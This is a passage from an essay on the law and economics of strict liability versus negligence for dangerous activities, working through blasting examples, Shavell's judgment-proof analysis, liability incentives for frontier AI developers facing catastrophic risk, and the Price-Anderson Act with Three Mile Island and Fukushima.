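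Fletcher objected to making defendants pay on the ground that they can spread the cost, because liability should depend on what they did and not on who they are. The 2010 Restatement also declines to base strict liability on loss spreading. A blaster with a small business may be less able to spread a loss than a neighbour whose house is insured. Keating can answer that a quarry owner pays because his business regularly produces this kind of injury, and that the ease of passing on the cost is only an added reason. This answer works for a business with enough customers and years of trading to collect the money, but not for a firm that causes one enormous accident early on, when it has collected almost nothing.

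### Fear and the limits of compensation

These arguments assume that payment is an acceptable substitute for leaving the neighbour alone. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) considered when it is. He began by claiming that people have rights which others may not infringe without consent, then asked why people should not be allowed to infringe them if they fully compensate the victim.

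Part of Nozick's answer is about fear. If you knew that someone might take your car next month and pay you in full for the loss and inconvenience, you would not spend the month in terror, but you probably would if you knew that someone might break your arm on the same terms. In a society that allowed assault with compensation, people who were never attacked would live in dread, and the attackers would pay them nothing for it. Nozick thought this was a reason to prohibit such acts outright.

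He also argued that full compensation leaves the victim only as well off as before, so the person who infringed her rights keeps the whole benefit of the exchange. If that person had needed her agreement, she could have bargained for a share.

But Nozick did not want to prohibit every act that might infringe a right, because people would then fear punishment for innocent accidents, and often nobody can identify the victim beforehand or ask her permission. He asked how small a chance of harm must be before imposing it no longer violates anyone's rights. He doubted that a theory of rights could offer a principled way to set a cutoff that falls as the harm gets worse.

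He therefore compared several ways of treating a risky act. The law could forbid it and punish anyone who does it, even if no harm results. It could permit the act if the actor compensates the people he injures, which is roughly what strict liability does. Or it could permit the act only if he compensates everyone he puts at risk, injured or not. Under this last rule, the quarry's neighbour would collect about $100 a year, or more if she is frightened. The people exposed could turn this rule into strict liability by pooling their payments to compensate whoever was hurt.

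Compensating everyone at risk would close the gap in Fletcher's theory, because the payment would come at the same time as the wrong. It would be hard in practice. The owner would have to find everybody within range and agree a figure with them, and courts have refused to compensate even a railway worker covered in asbestos dust for his fear of cancer. The argument from fear also depends on people knowing about the danger. A company that kept a risk secret would cause no dread, so Nozick would have less reason to stop it, though the other reasons, consent and a fair share of the gains, would still apply.

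Nozick thought that banning a risky activity could also create a duty to compensate. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) describes his central example, a protective agency that most people have joined. The agency may stop outsiders from enforcing their rights by themselves, because private enforcement spreads risk and fear, but it must then compensate them. Nozick also gave the example of an epileptic whom the law forbids to drive, although he might never have had an accident. Nozick argued that if the ban puts the man at a serious disadvantage in everyday life, the people it makes safer owe him compensation.

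### Taking for a price and asking first

Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972) gave lawyers a vocabulary for this choice by distinguishing three ways of protecting an entitlement, such as the neighbour's entitlement to be free of flying rock. Under a property rule, anyone who wants to take the entitlement must first get her agreement, at whatever price she accepts. Under a liability rule, he may take or destroy it without her agreement if he pays a price that a court sets. If the entitlement is inalienable, she may not sell it.

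According to Simons, Coleman thought that these rules help to define a right, as well as protecting it, by fixing the conditions under which someone may legitimately transfer it. If the neighbour is protected only by a liability rule, the quarry owner does not infringe her right when he blasts and pays, because she never had a right to refuse.

*Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.*, which New York's highest court decided in 1970, shows how much can depend on whether a court stops a harmful activity or makes the company pay for the harm. Dirt, smoke and vibration from a cement plant near Albany were damaging the land around it. The plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, while the trial court valued the permanent harm to the neighbours at $185,000. New York's earlier cases would have entitled the neighbours to an injunction. The court granted one but ordered it lifted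 once the company paid permanent damages, which would also cover future harm to the land.

With an unconditional injunction, the neighbours could have refused to sell or held out for far more than $185,000. Instead, the court gave them an amount of money that it set itself. Fletcher observed that the judges treated compensation as a matter of the parties' rights, but considered the economic effect of closing the plant in deciding whether to stop it. Judge Jasen, dissenting, objected that the majority was licensing a continuing wrong, and that the company would have little reason to reduce its pollution once it had paid.

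Calabresi and Melamed defended liability rules partly by pointing to such holdouts. If a hundred people live within range of the quarry and the owner needs every signature, each can demand most of his profit, and one refusal stops the work. This is a good argument against giving every neighbour a veto, but it does not show that the court sets the right price. A person who would accept no sum for a chance of being killed is not simply holding out for more money.

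Courts rarely treat careful blasting as wrongful and would ordinarily refuse to stop a quarry from doing it, yet strict liability makes the quarry pay for the harm. This makes the award hard to interpret for someone injured by the blasting. If it means the blasting was wrong, she was right to object, and compensation after the injury is a poor response.

Fletcher writes of taxing the activity, which suggests that liability is a price for carrying it on. On this reading, the owner may blast as much as he likes if he pays for the resulting harm. His neighbour's refusal has no legal weight, and she can dispute only the amount. This describes most of the law accurately, but it is hard to justify to her because it treats her safety as one of the owner's running costs.

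A licence, meaning permission on condition of payment, is somewhere between a condemnation and a price. India's Chief Justice Bhagwati took this view in the Delhi gas case, and Keeton's theory reaches it by a moral argument. A licence can have terms, such as compulsory insurance, and the authorities can withhold it from someone who could not pay. It protects the neighbour more than a price does, but the consent still comes from a government or a court. She can object that they should not have given it, and she may lose. If she has a vote and the same rule protects her from others, that partly answers her objection, but the answer is weak if she belongs to a small group living beside a dangerous activity that benefits everybody else.

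### When nobody can collect

Suppose the danger is a dam, which its owner has built with all reasonable care. If it fails, it will kill everyone in the valley, including the heirs who could sue and the owner who would have to pay.

Fletcher would compensate victims as a substitute for equal security. If a catastrophe leaves nobody to compensate, the victims have borne the unequal risk and received nothing in return. Keating's maxim has the same problem, because the people owed compensation are dead and those who would share the cost may be too. The price the court set in *Boomer* also has to be paid to somebody.

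Keeton's theory gives a different result. If building the dam is acceptable only on condition that the owner pays for the harm, and he could not pay for this harm, then he should not build it. Simons's duty of advance assurance leads to the same conclusion, because insurance is useless if nobody survives to claim on it. For this kind of disaster, conditional fault becomes a prohibition. Taken literally, it would prohibit the dam however remote the chance of failure, which is a stricter rule than most people would accept for a dam or Nozick would accept for risk in general.

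Paying residents for their exposure to the risk avoids part of the problem, because they can collect while they are alive. They would still have to accept money for the chance of losing everything, including the lives of children too young to agree. Neither a prohibition nor a rule requiring the owner to get consent before he fills the reservoir depends on anyone receiving payment, but under the consent rule a single resident could keep the reservoir empty.

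## What strict liability does to incentives, and where it stops working

Economists judge a liability rule mainly by what it leads people to do before an accident. Under strict liability, a quarry owner must pay for every injury he causes, while under negligence he must pay only for those he causes carelessly. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) shows that both rules make him careful, but only strict liability also makes him consider how often to blast, which Shavell called his activity level. This result depends on the owner being able to pay for the harm.

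### Three blasts

Suppose a quarry owner could set off three blasts this month, worth $1,000, $700 and $400 to him. Precautions cost $100 a blast and cut the expected harm to his neighbours from $800 a blast to $500. (This quarry is far more dangerous than the one in the earlier examples, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow.)

Under negligence, the owner takes the precautions because skipping them would save him $100 but expose him to $800 in expected damages. A court would find him careless without them, since they cost less than the harm they prevent. Once he has taken them, he owes his neighbours nothing, so each blast costs him only $100. He therefore carries out all three, although the third is worth $400 to him and costs him and his neighbours $600 together.

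Under strict liability, a careful blast costs the owner $600, with $100 for precautions and $500 in expected damages. He still takes the precautions, because without them he would expect to pay $800 in damages. The first blast leaves him $400 and the second $100, but the third would lose him $200, so he stops at two. Two blasts are also best for the owner and neighbours combined, with a net gain of $500, compared with $400 for one and $300 for three.

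Shavell's general version defines welfare as

W = a(x, y) − y × l(x)

where x is the level of care, y is the activity level, a(x, y) is what the activity is worth to the injurer after the cost of his care, and l(x) is the expected harm from each unit of activity. Under strict liability the injurer pays for all the harm, so W is also his own balance, and whatever is best for him is best overall. Under negligence, an injurer who takes the required care keeps a(x, y) and ignores the rest. He goes on adding activity until one more unit would bring him no benefit, however much harm it does to others.

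The result is similar when the injurer sells something in a competitive market. Under negligence, stone is too cheap and builders buy too much of it. Strict liability raises the price, so they buy less.

Shavell found an exception where the people at risk are the customers. Diners who know how often restaurants cause food poisoning will take that risk into account, so negligence leads them to eat out the right amount. If they misjudge the risk, only strict liability has this effect, because it adds the expected harm to the price of a meal and makes the restaurant compensate them if they fall ill. But he added that this holds only for harm that money can compensate, so a diner who underestimates the risk of dying will eat out too often even under strict liability.

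### The neighbour's side

Many accidents depend on the victim's behavior as well. Cars hit pedestrians more often when drivers drive more and when pedestrians walk more. Each group will choose the right number of miles only if it bears the whole cost of these accidents, but liability can't make both groups bear the whole cost at once. Shavell used this to prove that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can get both activity levels right. In theory, combining negligence with a tax on driving would solve the problem, because drivers would pay the tax without pedestrians receiving it, so both groups could bear the whole cost.

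Without such a tax, the choice of rule depends on whose activity it is more important to limit. Negligence gives victims a reason to limit their activity, while strict liability gives injurers a reason to limit theirs. Strict liability is clearly the better rule for a quarry, because the neighbour's activity is living in her house. Shavell thought this helped to explain why the law singles out ultrahazardous activities and keeping wild animals for strict liability, since both are distinctive and endanger people leading ordinary lives. He noted the resemblance to Fletcher's idea of non-reciprocal risk, but guessed that Fletcher would not welcome the economic interpretation.

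### What courts leave out

A court applying negligence could in principle ask whether the owner blasted too often. Shavell thought courts generally avoid such questions because answering them requires far more information than judging ordinary care. Courts would have to decide, for example, how many miles a person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce.

Anything else that courts leave out of the standard of care creates the same problem. If they do not consider how much a firm spends on safety research, a firm under negligence will spend too little. The same goes for precautions that courts cannot check. Shavell later gave the example of a construction firm with an ageing crane. The firm might buy a safer crane under strict liability, because it would pay for any accident, but keep the old one under negligence, knowing that nobody could easily show that it needed replacing.

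Judges can partly make up for this by requiring more care than would otherwise be worthwhile, which makes the activity less profitable and so less frequent. But if the standard is too demanding, injurers will find it cheaper to ignore it and pay for the harm, which in effect makes them strictly liable.

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that some failures of frontier AI models would come from behaviour that developers cannot predict or prevent with current science. A victim could not point to a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, so a negligence claim would fail, and only strict liability would make the developer weigh the risk of such failures when deciding whether to release the model.

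Ramakrishnan (2026) disagrees in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He accepts that few judges would let a jury hold a careful truck driver liable for taking a longer route because it was prettier. But he thinks that releasing a dangerous AI model despite a large remaining risk looks at least as much like carelessness as like too much activity, and that courts can treat it as carelessness. He cites Lord Reid's remark, in a 1951 English case about a stray cricket ball, that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. He also cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

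Ramakrishnan's argument is persuasive for a single reckless release. A jury would have little sympathy for a developer who released a dangerous model and said it could not have made the model any safer. The argument is weaker for the smaller decisions that make up an activity level, such as whether to train four models a year instead of three, or how many copies to run. A court would struggle to decide whether a developer had trained too many models or run too many copies, and strict liability would not require it to.

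Liability also affects what firms choose to find out. A company that tests its product for dangers creates records that a victim's lawyer can use to show it knew about them. Ramakrishnan worries that this gives AI developers a reason not to test, particularly as they lack the regulators who press other industries to do so. Strict liability should reduce the problem, because the victim does not need the records to win. But he points out that evidence of recklessness would still expose the developer to punitive damages.

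Negligence has an advantage as a deterrent because plaintiffs who must prove carelessness investigate a company's decisions and publicise what they find. Some research suggests that the damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it has to pay. The advantage may be small, since plaintiffs have reasons to look for such evidence under either rule. In a suit over the suicide of a teenager who had used ChatGPT, his estate alleges that OpenAI released the model over the objections of some of its safety researchers. OpenAI denies carelessness and says it tested the model thoroughly. The estate would want evidence of those objections even if it did not have to prove fault, because it can increase the damages.

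### Firms that cannot pay

So far the owner has always been able to pay. Lawyers call a person or firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay all the damages that a court would award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. He loses $30,000, exactly as he would if he had caused $30,000 of harm, so the other $70,000 has no effect on what he does. A firm with assets A and a probability p of causing harm L therefore expects to pay

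p × min(L, A)

where min(L, A) is the smaller of the two. If the owner of the original quarry had only $400,000 and no insurance, the 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 million injury would cost him $40 a year instead of $100.

Strict liability does less to discourage dangerous activities and encourage care when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear power station that could do billions of dollars of damage, although it would not build one if it had to bear the whole risk. It might also spend too little on safety once the station was built.

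Shavell showed that negligence preserves the incentive to take care better than strict liability does when a firm could pay only part of the damages. Taking care under strict liability only makes it less likely that the firm will have to pay, whereas a firm that takes the required care under negligence pays nothing, so it may still find care worthwhile.

In the example of the three blasts, suppose the owner's assets would cover only a quarter of the harm from an accident. Under strict liability, a careless blast now costs him $200 in expected damages instead of $800. Precautions would cost him $100 but reduce his expected damages by only $75, to $125, so he stops taking them. Under negligence, the same precautions reduce his expected damages from $200 to nothing, so he still takes them.

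| Share of the harm that the owner could pay | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| All | Two careful blasts, worth $500 overall | Three careful blasts, worth $300 |
| Half | Three careful blasts, worth $300 | Three careful blasts, worth $300 |
| A quarter | Three careless blasts, losing $300 | Three careful blasts, worth $300 |
| A tenth | Three careless blasts, losing $300 | Three careless blasts, losing $300 |

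The table leaves out the small chance of two accidents. On these figures, strict liability is better than negligence while the owner can pay at least 60 percent of the harm. Below that, he carries out the third blast anyway, so strict liability loses its advantage in limiting activity. If he can pay less than a third of the harm, he stops taking care under strict liability, but under negligence he keeps taking care until he can pay only an eighth. Other figures would change these thresholds, but strict liability generally stops inducing care sooner than negligence as the owner's ability to pay falls.

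One objection is that Shavell assumed care took effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later article, assumes that care costs money and reaches the opposite ranking, with strict liability producing more care than negligence. This is probably because a firm facing bankruptcy buys its precautions partly with money it would lose in an accident anyway, which makes them cheaper. The saving is proportional to the probability of the accident, so it could matter for a firm with a 30 percent chance of bankruptcy, but at 1 percent it makes precautions only about 1 percent cheaper.

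Insurance could restore the missing incentive, because an insurer that covers all the harm will charge for all of it. But a nearly judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy cover. If the man with $30,000 insures himself for $100,000, 70% of his premium pays for harm he would never have borne. If the law requires him to buy the insurance, he will carry on the activity only if it is worth its full expected cost.

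Compulsory insurance can make a firm more or less careful. If the insurer can check precautions and lower the premium for them, the firm will take the right ones. If the insurer can't do this, a fully insured firm has no reason to take any. Shavell imagined an electricity company with $200 million that the government requires to insure a nuclear station for $1 billion. The company might spend less on inspections and staff training than it would have if its own $200 million were at risk.

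The law could instead restrict the activity to firms with large assets, but this would exclude some that ought to take part. A chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage might have an expected harm of only $100,000, and a small firm might be willing to pay that much to run it. Shavell returned to both remedies in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) and found that each can improve behaviour but has these drawbacks.

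### Three safety regimes for an AI developer

Ramakrishnan applies this reasoning to frontier AI. Suppose a developer with assets below $1 trillion can release a new AI model in two ways. One carries a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1 percent risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability the developer has no financial reason to prefer the safer release, because it would lose everything in either disaster. Negligence gives it a reason, because a jury might find that it took reasonable care by choosing the safer release.

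The incentive to escape liability can be large. If the developer has $900 billion, a 1 percent chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $9 billion, so raising its chance of escaping liability by ten percentage points is worth $900 million. That is still much less than the $40 billion difference in expected harm between the two releases.

Ramakrishnan's second example assumes a possible catastrophe that would do $200 billion of harm, a developer with $5 billion in assets, and a 2 percent risk without safety measures. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and cuts the risk to 1 percent, an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5 percent, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1 percent. He argues that negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes. He does not add up the costs, but they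 are easy to work out for a risk-neutral firm, which treats a 1 percent chance of losing $5 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $50 million.

| Regime | Cost | Risk | Firm's total under strict liability | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
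| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $0.4 billion |

The firm's total cost is the cost of the regime plus the risk multiplied by $5 billion, and society's is the cost of the regime plus the risk multiplied by $200 billion. Under strict liability the firm chooses the basic regime, which has the lowest total cost for the firm but costs society five times as much as the comprehensive one. Moving from basic to advanced would cost the firm $40 million more and save it only $25 million in expected damages, but would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. If the firm has to pay for these measures out of its $5 billion, the totals change by less than $1 million and their order stays the same.

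Under negligence, the outcome depends on the standard the court applies. If the court requires the advanced regime, the firm can comply for $50 million and owe nothing, or keep the basic regime and face a total of $60 million, so it complies. This supports Ramakrishnan's argument.

But the same arithmetic does not support him on the comprehensive regime. If the standard of care is set there, complying costs the firm $200 million and ignoring it costs only $60 million, so the firm chooses the basic regime, as it would under strict liability, and accepts that a court would find it negligent. The comprehensive regime is $145 million more expensive than the basic one under strict liability and $140 million more expensive under negligence. Negligence therefore adds only $5 million to the firm's incentive to spend an extra $190 million on safety.

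Under Learned Hand's formula, the court would require the comprehensive regime, because moving to it from the advanced one costs another $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm. But if the court applied the formula correctly, the firm would adopt only the basic regime, whereas under a more lenient court it would adopt the advanced one. After a disaster, however, the lenient rule would leave victims with nothing if the firm had taken the required care, while strict liability would pay them $5 billion of their $200 billion loss.

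Ramakrishnan says the strength of the incentive depends on how closely the developer expects a court's standard of reasonable care to track reductions in risk. Certainty would not lead the firm to adopt the comprehensive regime, because it would lose by doing so even if a court were sure to clear it. Uncertainty does make the advanced regime less attractive. If the basic regime is certain to lead to liability, the firm will choose the advanced one only if it expects a better than 60 percent chance of persuading a court that it took reasonable care.

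That may be optimistic after a disaster that has caused $200 billion of harm. Ramakrishnan himself would make negligence claims easier by letting a jury infer carelessness from an AI model's dangerous malfunction, or by requiring the developer to prove that it was careful. He accepts that this would leave the developer only a small chance of escaping liability. The reform would help victims who cannot see what happened inside the company, but it would also bring negligence closer to strict liability and weaken the incentive he defends.

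Ramakrishnan also argues that under negligence, a firm's lawyers can tell its managers that following best practice will help protect the company from bankruptcy, but that they could not say this under strict liability. He overstates the difference, because a lawyer could still point out that the advanced regime halves the basic regime's 1 percent chance of bankruptcy. But she could not make that argument for a measure that reduced the harm from $5 trillion to $1 trillion without making a disaster any less likely.

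Neither rule does much to limit how many such AI models the firm releases. Suppose a new model is worth $100 million to the firm, leaving aside any benefit to other people. Even with the comprehensive regime, releasing it costs $400 million in safety measures and expected harm. The firm would still release it, because it expects to pay only $60 million under strict liability and pays only $50 million under negligence with an advanced standard. When the firm has $5 billion of assets and the possible harm is $200 billion, strict liability loses most of the advantage that Shavell claimed for it in 1980.

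### How rich are the developers?

Five billion dollars is a small figure for a leading AI company. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares to the public in 2026. If the firm in Ramakrishnan's example had that much to lose, the basic, advanced and comprehensive regimes would cost it about $1.32 billion, $705 million and $331 million under strict liability. It would choose the comprehensive regime, as society would want. The firm would switch to that regime once it had more than $37.5 billion to lose, which is less than a fifth of the harm. Strict liability can therefore produce the right level of care in a firm that could not pay for the whole disaster, provided that the remaining precautions are cheap enough.

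A company's cash does not necessarily go to victims. Thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and after a bankruptcy its suppliers might compete with victims for what was left. But its owners could lose more than victims could collect. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that investors expected the company's value to top $1 trillion. A large enough disaster could destroy most of that value, but customers and investors might leave whichever liability rule applied, so this possible loss is not a reason to prefer strict liability.

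Some of the harms that people fear from AI are also larger than $200 billion. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Anthropic told investors the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large for it to insure. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, argues for strict liability in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), partly because one failure could do more harm than any victim or insurer could absorb. The size of the potential harm is a good reason to want more precautions, but as the harm grows beyond what the developer can pay, strict liability makes the developer bear a smaller share of it.

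### Payable, bankrupting and uncollectable harm

Harm from a dangerous activity falls into three groups, according to how much of it the firm would pay for. In the first, the firm can pay for all of the harm. In the second, the harm exceeds the firm's assets, but victims can still sue and courts can still hear their claims. In the third, the harm leaves no claimants, no working court or no defendant.

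| What the firm expects to pay | Payable harm | Bankrupting harm | Uncollectable harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | p × L | p × A | 0 |
| Negligence, if it took the required care | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negligence, if it did not | p × L | p × A | 0 |

Bankrupting harm and uncollectable harm can look alike because in both cases the firm pays less than the harm it caused. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan similarly distinguish the judgment-proof defendant from the "disappearing" defendant, whom the law never reaches. They note that earlier writers had used the two terms interchangeably.

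The difference matters because the remedies for a firm that is too poor to pay do not work for uncollectable harm. The law can make a poor firm buy insurance, require it to hold more capital or let victims sue its parent company. But a developer with $1 trillion and one with $1 million both expect to pay nothing if their AI models kill everyone. A stricter standard of care or a higher award would not change that, because no court would be left to enforce either.

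A single activity can create all three risks at once, and liability then gives the firm the strongest incentive to reduce the smallest. Suppose a developer with $5 billion has an AI model that carries a 1 percent chance of doing $1 billion of harm, a 0.1 percent chance of doing $200 billion and a 0.01 percent chance of killing everyone. Under strict liability, its expected liability is $10 million for the first risk, $5 million for the second and nothing for the third. Halving the first risk is therefore worth $5 million to the developer. Halving the second would prevent $100 million of expected harm but is worth only $2.5 million to the developer, and halving the third is worth nothing to it.

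The bias is smaller if one precaution reduces all three risks. Better protection against theft of the model, for example, might prevent both minor crimes and disasters, and the developer would pay for it to avoid liability for the minor crimes. Some proposals for using tort law against uncollectable harm rely on this overlap. But damages for smaller accidents give the developer no incentive to take a precaution that works only against extinction.

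When damages for a harm could not be collected, a developer's remaining reasons to prevent it are conscience and its own survival. A dam owner who lives in the valley below has good reason to inspect the wall, whatever the law says, but his life is only a small part of what the dam puts at risk. Suppose an executive values his survival at $1 billion. If he considered only himself, a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction would cost him $100,000, so he would accept it for a $1 million bonus. If each of 8 billion people valued survival at only $1 million, the same chance would cost them $800 billion in total.

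His own survival gives him even less reason to hold back if he expects a rival to release an equally dangerous AI model instead, because he would lose the bonus without being any safer.

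## Nuclear power: liability without fault for disasters too large to insure

According to Dobbins (2019) in *Promise, Peril, and Procedure*, American electricity companies in the 1950s would not risk bankruptcy by building a nuclear plant, and private insurers would cover only about $60 million of damage. The companies were more cautious than the one Shavell later imagined, which would build a nuclear station that could do more damage than it could pay for.

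Congress broke the deadlock with the Price-Anderson Act, which became law on 2 September 1957. It capped total compensation for one nuclear accident at $560 million. Private insurance would pay the first $60 million and the federal government up to $500 million more.

A congressional staff director and Senator Clinton Anderson, one of the Act's two sponsors, picked $500 million as the halfway point between zero and a billion dollars, without calculating what an accident might require. Anderson said he wanted "some figure which would not frighten the country or the Congress to death". A government study in 1957 estimated that a very unlikely accident could do up to $7 billion of property damage, but Congress kept the figure. The figure limited only payment, and Congress left the federal agency that licenses reactors, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to control the probability of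 an accident.

### Who pays now

In 1975 Congress began shifting the government's share of the coverage to the industry, and by November 1982 the government had effectively stopped indemnifying large reactors. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* lists the coverage amounts as of July 2025.

| Layer | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $500 million per site | Insurers, for an average premium of about $1.5 million a site |
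| Retrospective premiums | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion from 95 reactors | The owners of all 95 reactors |
| Surcharge | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in all | The same owners |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | No fixed sum | Nobody, unless Congress votes more money |

ANI, the insurance pool that sells the first layer, describes the $500 million as a lifetime limit for each site, so one bad accident could use it up.

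A retrospective premium is one an owner pays after a loss instead of before it. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), if damage from an accident anywhere in the country exceeds the first layer, the owners of all reactors of 100 megawatts or more split the excess equally per reactor. A company whose only reactor did $100 billion of damage would therefore owe about $166 million, the same as a company whose only reactor had no accident.

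The money would also arrive slowly. Under the figures set in 2018, an owner owed up to $131 million per reactor but no more than about $20.5 million of that a year, so full payment could have taken more than six years. Congress limited the yearly charge because a larger one could ruin companies that had done nothing wrong. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress for the NRC, concluded that smaller companies and those with several reactors might be unable to pay more than $50 million a year.

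The same fund pays victims no matter who is legally responsible. If a faulty pump caused the accident, for example, the fund would cover the pump manufacturer's liability. Lawyers call this channelling. Because of it, insurers do not have to insure the same accident several times over. It also reassured suppliers, who had told Congress that they would probably stay out of the industry without some limit on liability. Many other countries channel liability more directly, by making the plant's operator the only party that victims can sue.

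Originally, victims still had to prove whatever their state's law required, which in many states was negligence. In 1966 Congress added a waiver of defences for an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", an accident that releases substantial radiation beyond the site and has caused, or probably will cause, substantial damage there. Once the NRC declares one, victims need to prove only their injury, its cost and the causal link to the radiation.

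This is strict liability, but the NRC controls whether it applies by deciding whether a nuclear accident is extraordinary, and no court can review that decision. With blasting, a judge decides whether the activity is abnormally dangerous. Causation would probably still be the hardest thing to prove for anyone who claimed for cancer years later, as it was for the asbestos workers.

All claims from one accident go to a single federal court. If they might exceed the cap, the court can pay out no more than 15 percent of the cap before approving a plan for sharing the money. The plan lets the court hold some back for people who fall ill later.

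### What victims receive in exchange

In 1973 an environmental group, a trade union and 40 people living near two plants that Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina sued to have the cap declared unconstitutional. A federal judge agreed in 1977. He found that the amount victims could recover bore no rational relation to what they might lose, that the Act encouraged irresponsibility about safety, and that victims received nothing in return for the limit. He also thought it unfair to put the cost of nuclear power on the people an accident happened to injure when society as a whole benefited.

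In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the district court's ruling. The justices were unanimous about the result, though three thought the plaintiffs had no right to bring the case. Chief Justice Burger held that the Price-Anderson Act gave victims a fair substitute for an ordinary lawsuit: an assured $560 million, a promise from Congress to do whatever was necessary if that ran out, and a right to compensation without proving fault. An ordinary lawsuit might have left them pursuing a company that soon ran out of money.

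The plaintiffs replied that the waiver of defences was an "idle gesture", since courts would probably hold nuclear companies strictly liable anyway. The 1977 Restatement's comments gave them some support, using a nuclear explosion as an example of an abnormally dangerous activity. If the plaintiffs were right, the waiver mainly spared victims delay and uncertainty. That is a good trade for victims if the damage is below the cap. But if the damage had reached the $7 billion in the 1957 study, the fund would have paid eight cents on the dollar.

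Congress's promise was supposed to cover the rest. Burger relied on it heavily, but Dobbins notes that nothing in the opinion suggests the Court would force Congress to keep it. The promise has some value, since it would be hard to abandon the victims of a national disaster, but their compensation would still depend on a vote.

Burger also rejected the claim that the cap encouraged irresponsibility. The cap did not change the NRC's licensing process, and he thought the company might suffer the largest damages in an accident, perhaps going bankrupt. He admitted that any cap would be arbitrary, because nobody knew enough about the odds or the damage to choose a correct one. He accepted this one because an accident exceeding it was extremely unlikely and Congress had treated it as a starting point.

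### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Nine months later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had money ready for victims by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom returned what they had not spent, and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. By the time the last litigation ended in 2003, the insurers had paid about $71 million, including $42 million for claims and $29 million for expenses.

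Private insurance covered all of this, so no other reactor owner had to contribute. The NRC decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the waiver did not apply. Three Mile Island shows that money can be paid quickly under the Act after a modest accident, but it did not test the cap or the shared premiums.

The Three Mile Island accident did support Burger's point about the company's own losses. Cleaning up the plant took about 12 years and cost roughly $973 million, nearly fourteen times what the insurers paid for liability. The NRC now requires owners to carry $1.06 billion of cleanup insurance at each site, which protects the company from part of such losses too.

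Japan chose a different rule in a 1961 statute, which makes the operator of a nuclear plant alone liable, without fault and without limit. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and a 45-foot tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant. The law excused operators from liability for damage caused by a natural disaster of exceptional severity, but the government did not treat the tsunami as one. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), was therefore liable for all the damage, but its compulsory cover was only 120 billion yen, about $1.5 billion at the time.

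TEPCO could not have paid the victims alone, so in September 2011 the Japanese government set up a body to supply it with money for them, which TEPCO and the other nuclear operators would repay over many years. In July 2012 the state put a trillion yen into TEPCO and took control of it. After the accident, Japan thus improvised something like the shared premiums that the United States had arranged in advance.

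Dobbins puts compensation to evacuees and others affected at around $60 billion, and decontamination outside the plant at nearly $17 billion in about the first five years. The American fund of $16.3 billion would cover about a fifth of that $77 billion. Arceneaux and colleagues put the total damage above $200 billion, and other estimates run from under $100 billion to about $500 billion. Part of the disagreement is about the evacuation, because some commentators think most residents could safely have gone home within months, which would have made much of the compensation unnecessary.

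Unlimited liability let Japanese victims claim far more money than the American cap would have allowed, but the state had to provide much of it. The rule had been in force for fifty years and did not prevent the accident. A single disaster cannot show how much care the rule produced, but research cited in *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) found that Japan's system of nuclear governance had allowed critical safety problems to persist despite formal compliance.

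### Is the cap a subsidy?

Arceneaux and colleagues say that the Act has met its aims at "a negligible cost to the public". This is right in budget terms, since the government no longer indemnifies large reactors and insurers paid for Three Mile Island. But the Act still subsidizes a reactor's owner if people nearby carry a risk that the owner would otherwise have to pay for. A 2016 study for the U.S. Department of Energy, which Dobbins quotes, called the subsidy "potentially substantial, although highly uncertain". It estimated that the benefit up to 2005 was worth at least as much as the government's whole research budget for civilian power reactors from 1954 to 1972.

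The uncertainty is easy to reproduce. Suppose a reactor has a yearly probability p of an accident that does L of damage, and the fund pays at most C. The expected loss that the fund leaves uncovered each year is

p × (L − C)

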